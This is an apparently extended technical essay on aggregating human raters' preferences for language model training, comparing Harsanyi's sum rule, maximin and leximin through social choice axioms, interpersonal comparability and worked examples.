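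People don't seem to settle the matter consistently. In a laboratory experiment on choices of this kind, reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018) found that the most common pattern was to pick the option with fair chances beforehand, then switch to the option with a fair outcome once the chances had resolved. Andreoni and colleagues offer two readings. The subjects may simply have been inconsistent over time, which would support Harsanyi. Or they may have been following a rule about fair treatment instead of ranking consequences, in which case the switch needn't be a mistake.

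For a language model, the coin toss is less hypothetical than it was for Diamond. If a model answers a prompt ten thousand times with an even chance of X and Y, each rater's favourite appears about half the time, so fair chances become roughly fair shares. Under the sum rule, this is no better than writing X every time.

The usual training objective does distinguish a mixture from its components, though for an unrelated reason. Suppose X and Y have equal reward and the reference policy writes each half the time. A policy that always writes X, or always writes Y, has a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ from the reference policy, while the even mixture has none. The objective penalises this divergence, so it ranks the mixture above both, as Diamond would, and violates premise 2. But if the reference policy had written X 99% of the time, the objective would rank a 99 to 1 split highest.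 One can reasonably say that the penalty is a precaution against unreliable rewards and not part of what the developer values, and that Harsanyi's theorem applies only to the reward term.

### A sum of what?

Amartya Sen objected that even if we accept all three premises, we still don't have utilitarianism. The theorem concerns VNM utilities, which only have to predict how a person ranks lotteries, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Weymark (2012) took up the objection again in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, the philosopher John Broome describes the gap between VNM utility and well-being as "the standard objection" to Harsanyi's case.

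The gap can change which response wins. Suppose the utilities in the running example are each rater's actual well-being, and the raters are cautious enough to rank lotteries by the expected value of $-1/b$, where $b$ is well-being. Such a person would trade an even chance of 9 or 1 for a certain 1.8, which is cautious but not absurd. The VNM utilities now add up to about $-1.24$ for A, $-0.60$ for B and $-0.64$ for C. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights therefore ranks B first, as maximin does, even though A has the most total well-being. If the raters are even more cautious and use $-1/b^k$ for a large $k$, the sum depends almost entirely on whoever is worst off. So the theorem by itself doesn't justify preferring total well-being to the lowest well-being, because the utilities it adds up already include people's attitudes to risk.

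Harsanyi answered that these attitudes to risk are the right thing to measure, because the risks people will run for something reveal how much it matters to them. A rater who would accept a coin flip between the best and worst responses over the middle one for certain tells us something about the relative sizes of the gaps between the three. That seems right within one person's preferences, but it's less clear that someone who dislikes gambling on principle should influence the total differently from someone who cares just as much about the outcomes and enjoys the gamble.

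Sen also objected to the weights. VNM utilities have no natural unit, so we can multiply rater 3's utilities by ten without changing how rater 3 ranks lotteries. A then has utilities (9, 8, 10), B has (5, 5, 50) and C has (7, 6, 30). With equal weights, B now wins with a total of 60, whereas A won before the change. Harsanyi's premises permit both choices. As d'Aspremont and Mongin put it, the formula isn't a utilitarian rule if its weights depend on the utilities being added.

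Their repair lets the numerical representations vary and requires a single ranking of utility lists, whatever responses produced them. Adding anonymity and strong Pareto then gives the plain sum. They also show that, in this setting, the independence axiom is equivalent to an axiom about comparing people, which economists call unit comparability. It requires the ranking to stay the same under a change of common unit and any set of individual offsets. The two axioms are linked because mixing a utility list $\mathbf{a}$ with a third list $\mathbf{c}$ turns rater $i$'s entry into $\lambda a_i + (1-\lambda)c_i$, which shrinks everyone's utilities by the same factor $\lambda$ and adds a constant that can differ from rater to rater. Maximin violates unit comparability, since an offset can change who has the lowest utility.

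Mongin (1994), whose earlier version of the theorem also lets the utilities vary, argues that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections but leaves several questions of interpretation open. d'Aspremont and Mongin conclude that the theorem is ethically no better and no worse than other characterisations of the sum rule. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) think economists have analysed Sen's critique too little, and they add assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion can be read as utilitarian. The extra structure supplies equal weights, but someone then has to justify putting the raters' numbers on one scale.

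Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, fix the weights differently. They first show that no rule can combine VNM rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity with two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. The first is that preferences about options outside the menu don't affect the ranking, and the second is that removing an option from the menu doesn't change the ranking of the rest. Relaxing the second condition slightly leaves exactly one rule, in which each person's best and worst options on the menu determine that person's weight. If they relax the first condition instead, each person's best and worst of all possible options determine the weight. Both rules are weighted sums, but a rater's influence depends on what else the model could have written.

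### Judgments that aren't about the rater's own good

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify making the population's average utility the target of reward learning. They acknowledge in a footnote that their utilities concern fixed outcomes, whereas the theorem needs utilities over lotteries. Under the theorem, rater 1's utilities of 9, 7 and 5 mean that rater 1 is indifferent between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B. Raters don't normally compare gambles like this. Bradley-Terry utilities come from how consistently a rater picks one response over another, and they need not match the utilities the theorem requires.

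In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the theorem fits most naturally with what they call welfare preferences, which concern only how an outcome affects one's own life. Developers often collect other kinds of preferences from raters. In one of the paper's examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up those answers may be a fair way to estimate immediate enjoyment, but it's a poor way to decide whether the model should generate the stories, because it leaves out the claims of the copyright holders.

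Judgments of harm are even further from the rater's own welfare. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of demeaning language, their low harm scores don't show that it does little harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters whom the harm would affect directly, or even giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. They allow that the reason may be epistemic, because the people affected tend to know more. That defence of a maximin-like rule would be very different from Rawls's. It would treat the lowest score as the best evidence, so it would fail wherever that score came from a careless rater.

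Rater 3 isn't the person grieving, so the score of 1 for response A could mean that rater 3 would hate to receive such a reply, expects the user to hate it, or thinks an AI system shouldn't talk about faith. Only the first is plainly a welfare preference. Harsanyi separated personal preferences from moral ones, and Heath (1988) quotes him as basing the moral ones on a serious attempt to give everyone's interests the same weight. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences from the total. So a developer who wants to rely on his theorem should probably ask raters what they would want for themselves, and most rating instructions don't include that question.

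### Behind the veil

Harsanyi had a second argument, which doesn't start from the Pareto axiom. An impartial observer ranks societies as if equally likely to be anyone in them. A rational observer then maximises expected utility, which here is the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society" (Harsanyi, quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*). Each person's utility gets equal weight because the observer has an equal chance of being each person.

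The observer has to imagine having rater 3's tastes as well as rater 3's position. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes Harsanyi's defense of this step, in which the observer accepts each person's own preferences and uses conversion ratios to put everyone's utilities into a common unit. Critics, including Weymark, replied that such ratios only impose a uniform scale and don't measure how strong anyone's preferences are.

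Rawls also had people choose behind a veil of ignorance, but he thought they would choose the maximin principle. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) restates his reasons. The people behind his veil have no basis for assigning any probabilities, equal or otherwise. They are choosing the basic structure of society once and for all, and they have to be able to honour the agreement even if they turn out to be at the bottom. He also thought that maximin would be easier to apply publicly because it only requires identifying the worst-off group, not measuring everybody's utility.

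Harsanyi replied in 1975 with *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He argued that someone who followed maximin in daily life could never cross a street, since the worst outcome is being run over. Similarly, a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and a good one in Chicago would have to take the dull job if the flight to Chicago carried any risk of a fatal crash, however small. He held that people without other information should treat the possibilities as equally likely. Since VNM utilities already reflect how people feel about risk, being extra cautious about those utilities would count the same caution twice.

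The last point answers a popular defence of maximin, that people behind the veil would want to play safe. If they do, their VNM utilities for bad positions are already very low, and the average takes this into account. The point doesn't answer Rawls's claim about probabilities or his worry about agreements that people can't keep.

Rawls's arguments don't apply well to individual responses. A developer who records which rater gave which judgment can count how many hold each view, and so doesn't have to be ignorant of the probabilities. An unwelcome reply about faith is also much less serious than a life at the bottom of society. Rawls himself said in the 1974 article that maximin was not for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi found it odd for basic moral principles to depend on scale. Still, if Rawls is right, the case for maximin is stronger for a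 model's overall behavior than for its answer to one prompt, and applying maximin to overall behavior turns out to be a different rule from applying it to each prompt.

### When to take the minimum

The profiles that showed maximin failing the averaging axiom can also describe two prompts that users send equally often. On prompt 1, response A has utilities (0, 4) and B has (1, 1). On prompt 2, A has (4, 0) and B again has (1, 1).

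| Plan | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| A on both | (0, 4) | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |

If the developer applies maximin to each prompt separately, B wins both times and each rater gets 1. If the developer instead applies it to the whole policy, comparing each rater's average over all prompts, A wins both times and each rater gets 2. Both procedures maximise the lowest utility and differ only in whether the developer takes the minimum before or after averaging over prompts.

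Taking it afterwards can never give a lower guarantee on average. For any policy $\pi$, if $u_i(x,\pi)$ is rater $i$'s expected utility on prompt $x$, then

$$\min_i\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[u_i(x,\pi)\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_i u_i(x,\pi)\big]$$

because the same rater must be the lowest throughout on the left, while on the right it can be a different rater on each prompt. The sum rule has no such gap, and picks A on both prompts whichever way the developer calculates.

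This is the timing effect in the title of Myerson's paper. His linearity condition requires that choosing in advance gives everyone exactly what they would expect from choosing later. Concavity requires only that nobody expects to lose by choosing in advance. The sum rule can satisfy linearity, but maximin satisfies only concavity. In the example, both raters double their utility under maximin if the developer commits to a policy before seeing the prompt.

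The two versions of maximin also avoid Harsanyi's conclusion by breaking different axioms. A developer who averages the lowest utilities has an expected-utility ranking, with $w(y) = \min_i u_i(y)$, but breaks the Pareto axiom by picking B twice when both raters would rather have A twice. A developer who takes the minimum of the averages respects both raters' wishes here but, like Diamond, strictly prefers a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) to either one, which breaks independence. Mongin and Pivato note that when everyone shares the same probabilities, it's possible to accept both the criteria for judging before the uncertainty is resolved and those for judging after. Harsanyi's theorem shows that accepting both leads to a weighted sum, so a supporter of maximin has to choose between them.

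Which version makes more sense depends on who sends the prompts. If the same people send both kinds many times, the averages describe what they get, and insisting on B looks wasteful. If some people only send prompt 1, an average that includes prompt 2 is a poor measure of their experience, and those who share rater 1's tastes get 0 every time. Work on language models mostly takes the minimum at the level of the policy. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines its objective this way for groups of raters, and *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses the same kind of definition.

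### One reward that implements maximin

It might seem that maximin can't work with a single reward, since it has to keep track of every rater separately. But for a whole policy, and with the usual drift penalty, there is always a single weighted sum that leads to the maximin policy. Write $U_i(\pi)$ for rater $i$'s expected utility over all prompts and $K(\pi)$ for the average KL divergence from the reference policy. The problem is

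$$\max_\pi \Big[\min_i U_i(\pi) - \beta K(\pi)\Big]$$

First, replace the minimum over raters with a minimum over weights. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average is never below its smallest member, and it equals the smallest member when all the weight is there. So the problem is the same as

$$\max_\pi \min_\lambda \Phi(\pi,\lambda), \qquad \Phi(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i U_i(\pi) - \beta K(\pi)$$

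We can picture an adversary who sees the policy and moves all the weight to the least satisfied rater.

Second, swap the order. With finitely many responses and raters, the policies and the weights both form closed, bounded, convex sets. $\Phi$ is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, and under these conditions a minimax theorem allows the exchange:

$$\max_\pi \min_\lambda \Phi(\pi,\lambda) = \min_\lambda \max_\pi \Phi(\pi,\lambda)$$

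*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses Ky Fan's 1953 version of the theorem for a related problem, in which the adversary chooses a reward function instead of weights on raters. For a problem of this kind, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) also proves that the best policy for the adversary's reward solves the original maximin problem.

Third, solve the inner problem. For fixed weights this is ordinary reward training with the reward $\sum_i \lambda_i u_i(x,y)$, so the exact solution from earlier applies:

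$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i u_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Substituting this back gives the value that the adversary has to minimise:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \lambda_i u_i(x,y)\Big)$$

This function is convex, so a minimising $\lambda^*$ isn't hard to find in principle.

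Training on the weights $\lambda^*$ gives the maximin policy $\pi^*$ itself, not just the same value. Let $v$ be the common value of the two problems. Then $\Phi(\pi^*,\lambda^*) \geq v$ because $\pi^*$ guarantees $v$ against all weights, and $\Phi(\pi^*,\lambda^*) \leq v$ because no policy gets more than $v$ against $\lambda^*$. So $\pi^*$ is a best policy for the reward with weights $\lambda^*$, and the drift penalty ensures that it is the only one. The pair $(\pi^*, \lambda^*)$ is a saddle point.

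The slope of $g$ in the direction of $\lambda_i$ is $U_i(\pi_\lambda)$, so at the optimum all raters with positive weight have the same expected utility, and no rater has less. In the running example, with $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that writes A, B and C equally often, rater 3 gets all the weight and still has the lowest expected utility, about 4.7.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) contains the same rewriting for groups, but its remark that a single group always receives all the weight isn't true in general. Suppose there are two responses, and each of two raters gives 1 to a different response and 0 to the other. The reference policy writes each response half the time, and $\beta = 1$. If rater 1 gets all the weight, the trained policy writes rater 1's favourite 73% of the time, and rater 2's expected reward is only 0.27. With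 equal weights, the policy still writes each response half the time and each rater's expected reward is 0.5, which is the maximin solution.

So a developer can implement maximin with one reward signal, and for a single training problem it looks exactly like Harsanyi's weighted sum. The difference is that the weights change with the problem. In the example with two prompts, suppose prompt 1 becomes four times as common as prompt 2, and ignore the drift penalty. Writing A on both prompts now gives rater 1 only 0.8 on average. The maximin policy writes A on prompt 2 every time but on prompt 1 only a quarter of the time, which gives each rater 1.4, and the weights are 0.75 for rater 1 and 0.25 for rater 2. (At these weights A and B tie on prompt 1, so the reward alone doesn't determine the quarter. A small drift penalty breaks the tie.)

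Now suppose the model learns to write a further response to prompt 1, with utilities (2, 2). The weights move to 0.5 each and both raters get 2, although neither has changed their mind about A or B. A policy optimised for the old weights would always choose the new response on prompt 1, giving rater 1 an average of 2.4 and rater 2 only 1.6. A developer who fits the weights once and then reuses the reward for a more capable model can therefore get a policy that is no longer maximin.

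The weights stop mattering when the prompt identifies the group whose preferences the model is serving. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that in this case the ordinary policy, trained without an adversary, is already optimal for the worst-off group. The model can give each group its own best response, so no group has to compromise for another.

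## What must be comparable between raters for each rule to make sense

So far the running example has assumed that a 5 from rater 1 means the same as a 5 from rater 3. Each rule needs only part of that assumption. To rank A against B by the sum rule, we must know whether raters 1 and 2 together gain more from A than rater 3 loses. For maximin, we must know who is worst off under each response, and which of those people is better off. In the 1970s economists stated these requirements as axioms, and found that only a few rules are left once we decide which comparisons between people are meaningful.

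### Comparability as an axiom

Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the number but not how hot it is. Amartya Sen applied the same idea to utilities in 1970. We specify what the utility numbers mean by listing the changes that would preserve their meaning, then require a rule to rank the responses the same way before and after any such change. Such a requirement is called an invariance axiom. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) compares six of them, five of which matter here. In the table, $\phi$ is any strictly increasing function, $\alpha$ is an offset and $\beta$ is a positive scale factor. A subscript $i$ means that each rater can have a different one.

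| Assumption | Changes that must not matter | What we can compare |
|---|---|---|
| No comparability, ordinal | $u_i \to \phi_i(u_i)$ | One rater's order of the responses |
| No comparability, cardinal | $u_i \to \alpha_i + \beta_i u_i$ | Also the sizes of one rater's own gaps |
| Unit comparability | $u_i \to \alpha_i + \beta u_i$ | Gains and losses between raters |
| Level comparability | $u_i \to \phi(u_i)$ | Which rater is worse off |
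| Full cardinal comparability | $u_i \to \alpha + \beta u_i$ | Gains, losses and levels between raters |

An assumption that allows more changes to the utilities leaves less meaning in the numbers, so fewer rules satisfy its axiom. The sixth axiom allows individual scale factors but only a common offset, yet it is equivalent to cardinal utility without comparability. If we multiply each rater's utilities by $\beta_i$, add 1 to all of them and divide by $\beta_i$ again, we have added $1/\beta_i$, an offset that can differ between raters.

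The three-response example shows which changes each rule can tolerate.

| Change | A | B | C | Sum rule | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (9, 8, 1) | (5, 5, 5) | (7, 6, 3) | A | B |
| Add 6 to rater 3 | (9, 8, 7) | (5, 5, 11) | (7, 6, 9) | A | A |
| Multiply rater 3 by 3 | (9, 8, 3) | (5, 5, 15) | (7, 6, 9) | B | C |
| Take every logarithm | (2.20, 2.08, 0) | (1.61, 1.61, 1.61) | (1.95, 1.79, 1.10) | C | B |
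| Double everything, then add 1 | (19, 17, 3) | (11, 11, 11) | (15, 13, 7) | A | B |

Adding an offset to rater 3's utilities raises all three totals equally, so it never affects the sum rule's choice. It does affect maximin's choice, which moves from B to C once the offset passes 2 and from C to A once it passes 5. Past 5, rater 3 is the worst off only under A, and even there has more than the lowest utility under B or C. Applying the same increasing function, such as the logarithm, to every rater's utilities has the opposite effect. It preserves their order, so maximin's choice stays the same, but it changes the sizes of the gaps that the sum rule adds up. Changing one rater's scale factor can change the choice under either rule.

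### Without comparisons, one rater decides

The classical theorems require a rule to rank all the responses, not just pick the best, for every possible utility profile with at least three responses. They also assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ranking of two responses depends only on the raters' utilities for those two. This assumption is attractive for language models because they can always write another response, and whether A is better than B shouldn't depend on what else the model might have written.

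Suppose we add Pareto indifference, which says that two responses tie if each rater gives both the same utility. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain that the rule then ranks responses only by their lists of utilities, using a single ranking of those lists. For example, if (9, 8, 1) is better than (5, 5, 5) in one profile, it is better in all of them.

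Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers utilities that are ordinal and can't be compared between people. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, a continuous ranking that puts one list above another whenever every rater prefers it must follow a single rater, the dictator. Sen showed that making the utilities cardinal doesn't help. When the rule compares two responses, independence lets it use only two numbers per rater, say rater 3's 1 for A and 5 for B. Whatever two numbers an increasing function turns these into, a positive scale factor and an offset can produce the same two. Whether the step from 1 to 5 is large depends on a third response, which independence forbids the rule from using.

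Treating raters equally fails if their utilities aren't comparable, even with only two raters. Suppose X has utilities (2, 1) and Y has (1, 2). Each list is the other with the raters swapped, so a rule that treats the raters equally ranks X and Y as tied. If we triple rater 1's utilities and subtract 2, and add 1 to rater 2's, X becomes (4, 2) and Y becomes (1, 3). Without comparability, they must still tie. But (1, 3) also ties with its swapped version, (3, 1), and both raters are better off with (4, 2) than with (3, 1), so X should rank above Y, which contradicts the tie.

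One way out is to drop independence, as the Borda count does, since the number of points separating A from B depends on how many other responses a rater puts between them. In their later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) note that a voting procedure of this sort produces comparisons between people as a by-product, but they doubt that the resulting ranking is adequate for judging people's welfare. In their own approach, an observer makes the comparisons before applying any rule, and they admit that others may disagree with that observer.

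### Comparing gains and losses gives the sum rule

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that, under unit comparability, the sum rule is the only one that satisfies independence, anonymity and the strong Pareto axiom. That axiom ranks one response above another if at least one rater prefers it and no rater prefers the other.

The proof is short for two raters. Raters 1 and 3 from the example give A utilities (9, 1) and B utilities (5, 5), which both sum to 10. Under unit comparability, we can subtract 5 from rater 1's utilities and 1 from rater 3's without changing the ranking, which leaves (4, 0) for A and (0, 4) for B. These are the same list with the raters swapped, so A and B tie by anonymity.

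The same works for any two lists with equal totals. If $a_1 + a_2 = b_1 + b_2$, subtract $b_1$ from the first rater's utilities and $a_2$ from the second's. The lists become

$$(a_1 - b_1,\ 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (0,\ b_2 - a_2)$$

and the two nonzero entries are equal because the totals were. If instead the first list has the larger total, we can raise one entry of the second list until the totals match. The raised list ties with the first and, by strong Pareto, is better than the original second list. So the larger total always wins.

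With more raters, d'Aspremont and Gevers repeat these steps. They sort both lists, subtract the smaller of the two entries at each position from both, and start again until only zeros remain. For example, A's (9, 8, 1) ties with a response that gives every rater 6. Sorting and subtracting turns the pair into (0, 2, 3) and (5, 0, 0), then into (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which contain the same numbers in a different order. They adapted the argument from John Milnor's work on decisions under uncertainty, which uses possible states of the world instead of people.

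The theorem assumes that gains are comparable but doesn't explain why they should be. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to supply the missing reason. They look for something outside the utilities that can serve as a common unit, as money does when an extra dollar adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever else that person has. More generally, the unit is a family of changes $\varphi_t$ to the situation, each adding $t$ units of some real or abstract good, such that for every person

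$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

A planner who relies only on the comparisons this unit supports, and who otherwise accepts Arrow's axioms, must then add utilities.

But a common unit doesn't always exist, and sometimes there are several. For people who rank lotteries by expected utility, Caradonna and Raines show that different units lead to adding plain utilities, adding utilities rescaled to each person's own range, or multiplying utilities measured from a baseline. In the running example, A has the highest sum of utilities and C has the highest product (with zero as the baseline), so someone still has to choose the unit on other grounds. Money is an awkward choice even where it works. Pivato (2009) points out in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that measuring the strength of preferences by willingness to pay favours the rich, for whom a dollar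 usually matters less.

### Comparing levels gives leximin, or its opposite

With level comparability, we can say that rater 3 is worse off than rater 1, but not whether a gain for one is larger than a loss for the other. A rule that uses only this information can do very little to balance one rater's gains against another's losses.

Suppose raters 1 and 3 disagree about two responses with utilities (9, 1) and (5, 4), so that rater 3 is worse off under both. An increasing function can turn 1, 4, 5 and 9 into 1, 1.01, 2 and 1,000. If the rule ranks (5, 4) above (9, 1), it must also rank (2, 1.01) above (1000, 1), where the worse-off rater gains 0.01 and the other loses 998. If it ranks (9, 1) above (5, 4), the better-off rater must win every such conflict. The two responses can't tie. If they did, (5, 3) would also tie with (9, 1), because 1, 3, 5 and 9 are in the same order as 1, 4, 5 and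 9, but (5, 4) is better than (5, 3) by strong Pareto.

To extend this to more raters, d'Aspremont and Gevers add separability, which requires that raters who are indifferent between two responses have no influence on how the rule ranks those responses. Together with independence, anonymity, strong Pareto and level comparability, this leaves only leximin and leximax, which favours the best-off rater and uses the rest only to break ties. Adding a weak equity axiom excludes leximax and leaves only leximin.

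Peter Hammond had already reached leximin in 1976 by assuming more about equity. In the strict form that d'Aspremont and Gevers use, his condition requires the worse-off person to win whenever two people disagree, one is worse off than the other under both options, and everybody else is indifferent. It leads from A to B in three steps:

$$(9, 8, 1) \;\prec\; (4, 8, 2) \;\prec\; (4, 4, 3) \;\prec\; (5, 5, 5)$$

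The first step takes 5 points from rater 1 and gives 1 to rater 3, who remains the worse off of the two. The second does the same with rater 2, who loses 4 points. The last makes everyone better off. Together, this equity condition, anonymity, strong Pareto and independence imply leximin without any invariance axiom. So the case for leximin doesn't have to rest on not knowing how raters' gains and losses compare. But anyone who accepts the equity condition already accepts that a tiny gain for the worse-off person outweighs any loss to the other.

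Maximin needs a different theorem because it breaks both strong Pareto and separability. Blackorby and Bossert report that if we keep continuity and require only that a response rank higher when every rater prefers it, then anonymity and level comparability leave only the rules that always follow the rater at one fixed position, counting from worst off to best off. With three raters, a rule can follow the lowest, the middle or the highest, and in the example these rules pick B, A and A respectively. Level comparability therefore allows the median as well as maximin, so a developer who wants to protect the worst-off rater needs a separate axiom.

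### When both comparisons are possible

In d'Aspremont and Gevers's 1977 comparison, the sum rule and leximin satisfy the same axioms except the invariance axioms. They reject choosing between the rules by which comparisons are easier to make, though levels look easier to compare because that needs only an order. Once we allow any comparisons between people, they think, the natural assumption is full cardinal comparability, which permits comparisons of both levels and units. Maskin likewise calls unit comparability on its own a somewhat arbitrary basis for the sum rule.

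Allowing both kinds of comparison adds surprisingly few rules. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, with at least three people, any rule satisfying anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and the weak equity axiom either is leximin or always ranks a larger total higher, with some freedom in how to break ties. Maskin's theorem, from the same year, replaces the equity axiom with continuity, which leaves only the sum rule.

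His proof starts from Gérard Debreu's result that continuity, separability and strong Pareto together imply that the rule adds up transformed utilities. Anonymity makes the transformation $g$ the same for everyone, and we can set $g(0) = 0$ and $g(1) = 1$. He then has to show that $g$ is a straight line.

Let $m$ be the utility at which two raters with $m$ each are exactly as good as one with 1 and one with 0, so that $g(m) = \tfrac12$. Full comparability requires the balance to survive any common offset and scale factor. So for all $a > b$

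$$g\big(b + (a-b)m\big) = \tfrac12\big(g(a) + g(b)\big)$$

Applying this to the pair 1 and $m$ gives $g(2m - m^2) = \tfrac34$, and applying it to $m$ and 0 gives $g(m^2) = \tfrac14$. Applying it once more, to the two utilities just found, gives

$$g(3m^2 - 2m^3) = \tfrac12 = g(m)$$

Since $g$ is strictly increasing, $3m^2 - 2m^3 = m$. The only solution between 0 and 1 is $m = \tfrac12$, so the balance point is always halfway between $a$ and $b$. A continuous function with this property is a straight line, and the rule adds up the utilities themselves. (This is a slightly shortened version of Maskin's algebra.)

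Separability does much of the work here, and not everyone accepts it. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, considers it the least legitimate of the axioms. Without it, full comparability also admits rules that give each rater a weight according to rank, with larger weights for those who are worse off. Kevin Roberts described a still wider family in 1980. If we keep only independence, continuity and the requirement to prefer what every rater prefers, full comparability allows any rule of the form

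$$W(\mathbf{u}) = \bar{u} + g(u_1 - \bar{u}, \dots, u_n - \bar{u})$$

that respects those conditions, where $\bar{u}$ is the average utility and doubling every deviation from it doubles $g$. A common offset raises only the first term, and a common scale factor multiplies both, so the ranking survives either change. Setting $g$ to zero gives the sum rule. Setting it to the lowest deviation gives maximin, and taking a fraction of the lowest deviation gives a mixture of the two. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion*, describes the rules that full comparability permits as weighted sums whose weights can vary, which fits maximin well, since it puts all the weight on whoever is lowest.

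Engineers now use these results when several people share a system. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which concerns power generation, and *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) both tie the choice of formula to the comparisons the designer is willing to make.

### What swapping two raters' numbers assumes

Swapping rater 1's numbers with rater 3's tests equal treatment only if the numbers mean the same thing for both, so anonymity needs comparability to work as a fairness condition, although nearly every theorem so far has presented the two as separate. Suppose rater 1 scores responses from 0 to 10 and rater 3 scores them from 0 to 100. Adding up the raw scores satisfies anonymity, because the total doesn't depend on who gave which number, but it gives rater 3 about ten times as much influence.

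Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, repair the axiom by swapping each person's measurement scale along with the numbers. Voting doesn't have this problem. Two raters' whole ballots can be exchanged without comparing the numbers on them, so the Borda count can treat raters equally without comparing their utilities.

The difficulty is more serious for the sum rule's theorem. The two-rater proof relied on (4, 0) and (0, 4) being swaps of each other. But unit comparability also lets us add 100 to rater 3's utilities, which turns the vectors into (4, 100) and (0, 104), and these aren't swaps of each other. Nebel (2023) points out in *Ethics without numbers* that if levels aren't comparable, rater 3 can't have the same level as rater 1, so there is nothing to swap and anonymity imposes no constraint.

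The proof needs a stronger condition, which Nebel calls interval anonymity. Swapping the raters' gains and losses must not change whether a move is an improvement. In the two-rater example, moving from B to A gives rater 1 four points and takes four from rater 3. If that were an improvement, the swapped move, which takes four from rater 1 and gives four to rater 3, would be an improvement too. But the swapped move leads from A back to B, and both directions can't be improvements, so A and B must tie. Nebel proves that interval anonymity and strong Pareto lead to the sum rule without any invariance axiom, so anyone who accepts that equal gains and losses cancel out, whoever receives them, has already accepted nearly everything the sum rule claims. Nebel concludes that the original theorem is a much weaker argument for adding utilities than it seemed.

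### When raters are roughly comparable

Comparisons between people can also fall between exact and meaningless. Sen studied such cases, and Pivato develops the idea further. In Pivato's example, Zara and her family and friends are healthy and safe, while Juan's family and friends are dying of a hemorrhagic fever or suffering in a concentration camp. It's hard to deny that Zara is better off, even if we couldn't rank two people in similar circumstances. Rough comparisons like this don't let us rank every pair of options, but they let us rank many more than the Pareto axiom does.

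For the sum rule, the relevant question is how far the raters' scale factors could differ. Suppose we trust the utilities of raters 1 and 2 but rater 3's might need multiplying by some positive $k$. The totals are

$$\text{A: } 17 + k, \qquad \text{B: } 10 + 5k, \qquad \text{C: } 13 + 3k$$

A has the highest total when $k$ is below 1.75, and B has the highest total when $k$ is above 1.75. A developer who knows only that $k$ is below 1.75 therefore knows enough to choose A. C never has the highest total, whatever positive scale factors we give the three raters. Every rater likes the earlier coin toss between A and B at least as much as C, and rater 2 likes it more, so at least one of A and B always has a higher weighted total than C.

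The bound also holds when all three factors are uncertain. Going from B to A gives raters 1 and 2 a total of seven points and takes four from rater 3, so A wins as long as no rater's factor is 1.75 or more times another's. A similar calculation works for offsets under maximin. If the units are right and no two raters' offsets differ by 2 or more, B still has the highest minimum. In this example, a fair amount of error in the comparisons each rule needs would not change its choice.

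If $k$ could be anything from 1 to 3, the sum rule can't rank A against B, but the model still has to produce a response. What to do next depends on why the comparison is incomplete. Pivato distinguishes an epistemic reading, on which there is a true comparison that we don't know, from a metaphysical one, on which no such fact exists. On the epistemic reading, a developer can put probabilities on $k$ and compare the expected totals. Since each total is linear in $k$, only the mean of $k$ matters, and A wins if that mean is below 1.75. On the metaphysical reading, there is no true value of $k$ to estimate, so more data wouldn't settle the choice.

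### Do limits of measurement justify the axioms?

The classical theorems assume invariance on the grounds that a ranking shouldn't depend on arbitrary units. But Sen noted in 1977 that doubling every utility could mean either halving the unit of measurement or making everyone twice as well off, and that the axiom requires the same ranking in both cases.

Morreau and Weymark use an example with two people to illustrate the difference between a change in well-being and a change in the unit used to measure it. Option $x$ gives them 40 and 70, and option $y$ gives them 50 each. Suppose a planner maximises the total as long as nobody falls below 25, and otherwise protects the worst off. The planner chooses $x$ because its total is 110, against 100 for $y$. If both people's well-being halves under every option, $x$ gives 20 and 35, $y$ gives 25 each, and the planner switches to $y$. If only the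 unit changes, the threshold changes along with the numbers and the planner stays with $x$. The planner's behavior seems reasonable in both cases, but the usual axioms rule it out because they depend only on the numbers.

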